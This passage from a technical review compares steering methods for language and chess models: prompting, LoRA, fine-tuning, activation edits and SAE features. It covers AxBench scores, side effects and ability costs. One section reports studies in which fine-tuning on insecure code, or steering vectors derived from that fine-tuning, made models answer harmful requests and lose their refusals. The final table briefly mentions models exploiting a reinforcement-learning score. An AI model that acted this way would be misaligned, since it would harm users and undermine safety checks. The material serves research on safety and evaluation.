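The measured benefit is small. Across nine combinations of model and task, joint training with this constraint beat every method used alone in three, by 0.1 to 0.6 points, tied for best in two, and fell short in four. The paper reports gains of up to 3.8 points, which matches the difference between joint training (88.5%) and a small LoRA adapter (84.7%) on yes-or-no questions. A larger LoRA adapter reached 88.4% on the same questions. The theory gives a good reason to combine the methods, but these results are weak evidence that doing so is worth the trouble.

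### AxBench: one benchmark for all the methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer. The tests used two instruction-following models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with activation edits at two layers of each.

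For each concept, the methods could learn from 72 answers that contained it and 72 that didn't. A language model then judged the steered answers from 0 to 2 on three questions: whether the concept was present ($c$), whether the answer addressed the instruction ($i$), and whether the text was fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer with scores of 1, 2 and 2 gets 1.5 overall, and a zero on any question makes the overall score zero. A model that only repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" therefore gets zero. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength using half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

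| Method | What it changes | Average score (0–2) | Wins against an SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | Input | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT, a trained low-rank edit | Activations | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | Weights | 0.676 | 88.8% |
| LoRA | Weights | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1, a single trained direction | Activations | 0.543 | 81.8% |
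| Difference of means | Activations | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | Activations | 0.165 | 50.0% |
| SAE feature chosen with the training examples | Activations | 0.157 | 48.8% |
| Linear probe | Activations | 0.098 | 43.0% |

Three other activation methods scored below 0.13. Wu and colleagues group LoReFT with fine-tuning because it needs training, although it doesn't change the model's weights. The larger divide in this table is between methods trained to produce the wanted answers and vectors taken from statistics or a detector.

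A method that detects a concept well may still be poor at steering toward it. Linear probes scored 0.940 at detection and difference-of-means vectors scored 0.942, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the probes were among the worst steering methods.

Prompting's lead over LoReFT grew with model size. In the tests with edits at layer 20, prompting scored 0.731 and LoReFT 0.722 on the smaller model, and 1.075 and 0.777 on the larger one. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) point out in *Steering LLMs?* that the comparison may be unfair, since developers trained these models to follow instructions. Most chess models have had no such training, so the ranking is weak evidence of how the methods would compare on them.

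### What later work changed

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, studied what a successful prompt does to the activations. They ran the same answer through a model with and without the prompt and subtracted the activations. The prompt changed some tokens strongly and barely affected others, whereas an ordinary steering vector pushes every token equally. They therefore trained an edit whose strength depends on the token:

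$$h' = h + \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(w\cdot h + b)\,z$$

$z$ is the steering direction, and $w$ and $b$ determine its strength at each token. Training makes the edited activations resemble those the prompt produced, using only examples where the prompt worked.

Applied at every layer, this method scored 0.871 on the smaller Gemma model and 1.120 on the larger one, while prompting scored 0.731 and 1.075. AxBench's conclusion that prompting beats all activation steering therefore no longer holds on the benchmark's own score. Fixed vectors trained the same way at every layer scored 0.783 and 1.053, while ReFT-r1 scored 0.509 and 0.630 at a single layer. Most of the gain over ReFT-r1 therefore seems to come from the training method and from editing more layers, rather than from varying the strength by token.

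On the smaller model, the answers also became noticeably less relevant to the instruction. Prompting still worked better than activation steering for many formatting requests, such as answering in a given number of sections. Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7% of these when prompted and at most 71.9% with activation steering alone. Combining the two raised this to 93.1%, with almost no loss of coherence.

SAE steering scores have also partly recovered. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found that many features respond to a concept in the input text but have little effect on the model's output. Selecting features by their effect on the output nearly tripled the SAE scores on Gemma-2-9B. At layer 31, SAE features became the best activation method in their comparison.

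Jørgensen and Hansen looked for SAE features that were active in posts with a particular tag on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. For several forums, steering with the best-matching features scored about as high as LoRA did in AxBench, but lower than prompting. They kept only the 50 best matches per forum, so the result shows that some features steer well, but not that an SAE has a good feature for every concept a user may want.

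### Side effects across 67 behaviours

AxBench scores don't measure whether steering changes a model's honesty, caution or mathematical ability. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering toward one behaviour affects others. Their 67 behaviours include concision, thoroughness and the detection of harmful intent.

They built a difference-of-means vector for each of 67 behaviours in three language models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. In each model, 47 to 52 of the vectors reliably changed the intended behaviour. They applied each of those vectors at five strengths to 96 prompts, and a language model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. This took about 128,000 answers per model.

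For each steered behaviour $i$ and measured behaviour $j$, the matrix entry $M_{ij}$ is the average slope of the score for $j$ as the strength of vector $i$ increases. A positive entry means steering toward $i$ also increases $j$.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per vector. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the usable range of strengths, while random vectors changed scores by about 0.007. One pattern explained about 64% of the variation in the matrix, with many vectors making answers either more elaborate or more terse and other behaviours changing along with this.

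Researchers often check for side effects by measuring the cosine similarity between two steering vectors. In these tests, even the best version of this measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that side effects often aren't symmetric, but cosine similarity is. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. A vector's similarity to the refusal direction also didn't predict its effect on refusals.

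Ong and colleagues then tried to forecast the effects using only text from the unsteered model. They trained a probe $r_j$ to recognise each behaviour at a later layer, and a linear map $T$ to predict the later layer's activations from those at the steering layer. The forecast is

$$\hat M_{ij} = r_j \cdot (T v_i)$$

The vector $v_i$ describes how the researcher steers the model, and the probe $r_j$ describes how the other behaviour appears later on. Swapping the two behaviours changes both the vector and the probe, so the forecast for the effect of $i$ on $j$ can differ from the forecast for the effect of $j$ on $i$.

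The forecast got the sign right 68–78% of the time for the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, while always guessing the more common sign was right 50–58% of the time. The forecast was much worse at ranking all the effects of a vector, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.79 to 0.91 when the measurements were repeated on other prompts. How much a behaviour usually changes was a better predictor of the size of an effect than the forecast. The forecast is useful for deciding which effects to test first, but they still need to be measured.

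The measurements depend on the judge, a language model. A second language model agreed closely with it, but human raters reproduced its ordering for only 4 of the 15 behaviours checked.

### How much ability a steering vector costs

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) asked how strongly a steering vector can be applied before the model loses too much general ability. Raj used difference-of-means vectors from matched pairs of answers to steer seven behaviours up and down in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, for 56 cases in total.

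For each case, Raj looked for the strength that changed the behaviour most while keeping losses within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on three tests of knowledge and reasoning. The limit applied to the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, not to the average loss. Raj then fixed the strength and repeated every measurement on new questions.

| Allowed loss per test | Cases with a usable strength | Cases that passed again on new questions |
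|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

At the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 vectors still changed the behaviour as intended, but only 9 stayed within the limit on every ability test. Raj notes that some of these failures may reflect uncertainty from the limited number of questions rather than a real loss of ability.

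Tests not used to choose the strength showed further damage. At the 3-point limit, accuracy on school-level maths problems fell by an average of 10.2 points, though that test had only 64 questions and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases. The models also became worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity (the exponential of cross-entropy) rising by 6.6% on average.

The vectors had been selected on multiple-choice questions, and their effects didn't always carry over to free writing. For sycophancy, meaning agreement with the user regardless of the facts, the average score on a scale of 0 to 4 was 1.35 when steered down, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when steered up. For hallucination, steering in either direction raised the score from 1.86 to about 2.08, even when it was meant to lower it.

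### Damage from steering compared with damage from fine-tuning

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 23 methods, including prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning, on the same two Gemma models as AxBench. Eleven of their 15 measures track side effects, among them knowledge, maths, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. They convert each loss to a share of that measure's range and average them:

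$$D = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11} \frac{\text{loss on measure } j}{\text{range of measure } j}$$

Heyman and Vandeputte's token-dependent edit raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with $D$ at 0.11 and 0.12. It had a stronger effect than prompting but also more side effects, and no activation method beat prompting's effect without more side effects. This comparison weights all eleven measures equally, so someone who cares mainly about one of them might rank the methods differently.

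The table below directly compares the two families of methods on Gemma-2-2B. Gains and losses are in points on a scale from 0 to 2. The last column gives the share of the improvement in overall score that remained when the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English.

| Method | Concept gain | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
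| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 68% |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 79% |
| Token-dependent edit, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 66% |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

Neither fine-tuning nor activation steering is consistently better. LoRA had a much better trade-off than difference of means, with more than three times the effect and about a ninth of the fluency loss. But full fine-tuning made answers less relevant than either of the two strongest activation edits did, though this comparison is rough because the figures for full fine-tuning cover 13 concepts and those for the other methods cover 50. Difference of means also has the practical advantage of keeping a relatively large share of its effect with only a few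 examples, while LoRA and the token-dependent edit needed more.

### Broad misalignment from a narrow task

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws and found that the models also gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects, a side effect known as emergent misalignment. Later studies produced it by fine-tuning on bad medical advice and risky financial advice, and even by training only a rank-1 LoRA adapter.

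Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether steering vectors can have the same effect. They fine-tuned a model on insecure code, ran it and the original model on the same 6,000 coding requests, and averaged the difference in activations:

$$v = \text{mean}\big(h_{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_{\text{base}}\big)$$

They then added $3v$ to the original model at selected layers and gave it 313 harmful requests, most of them unrelated to code. The table shows how often each model's answers were both harmful and coherent.

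| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.4% |

On this test, narrow fine-tuning clearly weakened the safety of the four Qwen models but not of Gemma or Llama. On a second set of harmful requests, it raised the rate of harmful answers in all six models. Steering raised the rate further in every model on both sets. The steered models' harmful answers also contained less out-of-place code, which would make the answers easier to use.

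Cao and colleagues conclude that steering is generally more dangerous than the fine-tuning it comes from, but this depends heavily on the steering strength. On Qwen3.5-27B, adding the steering vector $v$ once gave a harmful rate of 0.3%, while adding $2.5v$ gave 37.4%. At $5v$ the rate was zero, but only because just 4 of the 313 answers were coherent. A low harmful rate is therefore reassuring only if the answers are still coherent.

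Cao and colleagues' test also measures something narrower than emergent misalignment. They used direct harmful requests, so their results may mostly show a loss of refusals. Betley and colleagues' misaligned models often still refused such requests while giving disturbing answers to open-ended questions.

Their vectors came from models that fine-tuning had already made harmful. Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code had no comparable effect, so the study doesn't show that ordinary steering vectors cause broad misalignment. But Cao and colleagues describe earlier work in which vectors for harmless purposes, such as answering in a fixed data format, made it easier to get harmful answers from models. A developer who tests only the model's weights would miss both problems, because the vector is added later.

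### Where the chess results agree

In chess, SAE edits were also weak when Davis and colleagues used them to delete pieces, but they helped Maia-2 when Jiao and colleagues chose features for the relevant concept. This fits the later AxBench results, where the choice of feature mattered a lot.

In chess, strong steering also had similar side effects with guidance, DPO and large activation edits, so they aren't specific to activation steering.

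The main disagreement is over probe vectors, which were nearly useless for steering in AxBench but worked best for deleting a chess piece. This is probably because a board probe identifies exactly the fact the researcher wants to change, and the model's later layers already use that fact to produce legal moves. Steering with a probe that recognises text about a bridge doesn't necessarily make a model write about one.

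Other language-model results have no tested counterpart in the chess studies covered here:

- **Cross-effects.** The closest chess result is the modest spillover from style delta vectors, which change weights, not activations. Chess would suit a full matrix well, because a program can count queen trades, checks and pawn moves without a language model as judge.
- **Ability limits checked on new data.** Karvonen set a limit on illegal moves, but nobody has fixed an edit's strength and then tested it on separate measures, such as endgame play or the prediction of human moves.
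- **Broad misalignment.** Chess models have no refusals to lose. A researcher could still test whether fine-tuning on one bad habit, such as early queen moves, spreads to unrelated positions. Yusuf's failed attempt to train Chess-GPT without the capture symbol, which damaged its play even with the symbol present, shows that narrow fine-tuning can do unexpected harm in chess.

### Choosing a method

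If the model can already interpret the request, it makes sense to try changing the input first, since this takes little effort and leaves nothing to undo. Otherwise, the choice between fine-tuning and activation steering depends mainly on the available data and on whether the model can already do what the user wants. A fixed vector shifts something the model already computes, so it is a poor way to add behaviour the model has never learned.

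| What one has | What one needs | Method that fits | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model trained with ratings or written instructions | A reversible change within the range of its training data | Change the rating or the prompt | Try a wrong instruction in the same wording, and measure actual strength in games |
| Contrast pairs, such as games by strong and weak players, and access to activations | A reversible, adjustable shift in a broad tendency | A difference-of-means vector | Compare with random vectors, then test abilities that played no part in choosing the scale |
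| Exact labels for an internal property, such as the piece on each square | A precise change to one fact | A probe vector in the middle layers | Judge moves by the altered board, and read the other squares for unwanted changes |
| About a hundred examples of the behaviour and the means to train | A strong effect that one can switch off | A trained activation edit | Test relevance, fluency and safety on new prompts with the edit switched on |
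| About 20 games by one player, and a model already trained on many individuals | Imitation without changing the shared network | A player vector | Swap in the vector of another player with the same rating and openings |
| Thousands of labelled games and access to weights | A lasting change, including habits the model rarely shows | LoRA, or full fine-tuning if LoRA falls short | Measure cross-entropy on new games, and compare ordinary play with a saved copy of the original |
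| Games paired with descriptions, and a model that already reads text | Closer obedience to instructions | DPO with anchors to the original model | Measure strength under every prompt, and cross-entropy under the right description |
| A program that can score results, but no examples to imitate | New behaviour absent from the data | Reinforcement learning, starting from a model that sometimes succeeds | Look for ways the model exploits the score, and test whether it still predicts human moves |
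| Unlabelled activations | Ideas about what the model represents | An SAE | Change each promising feature and see whether the output changes as its label predicts |
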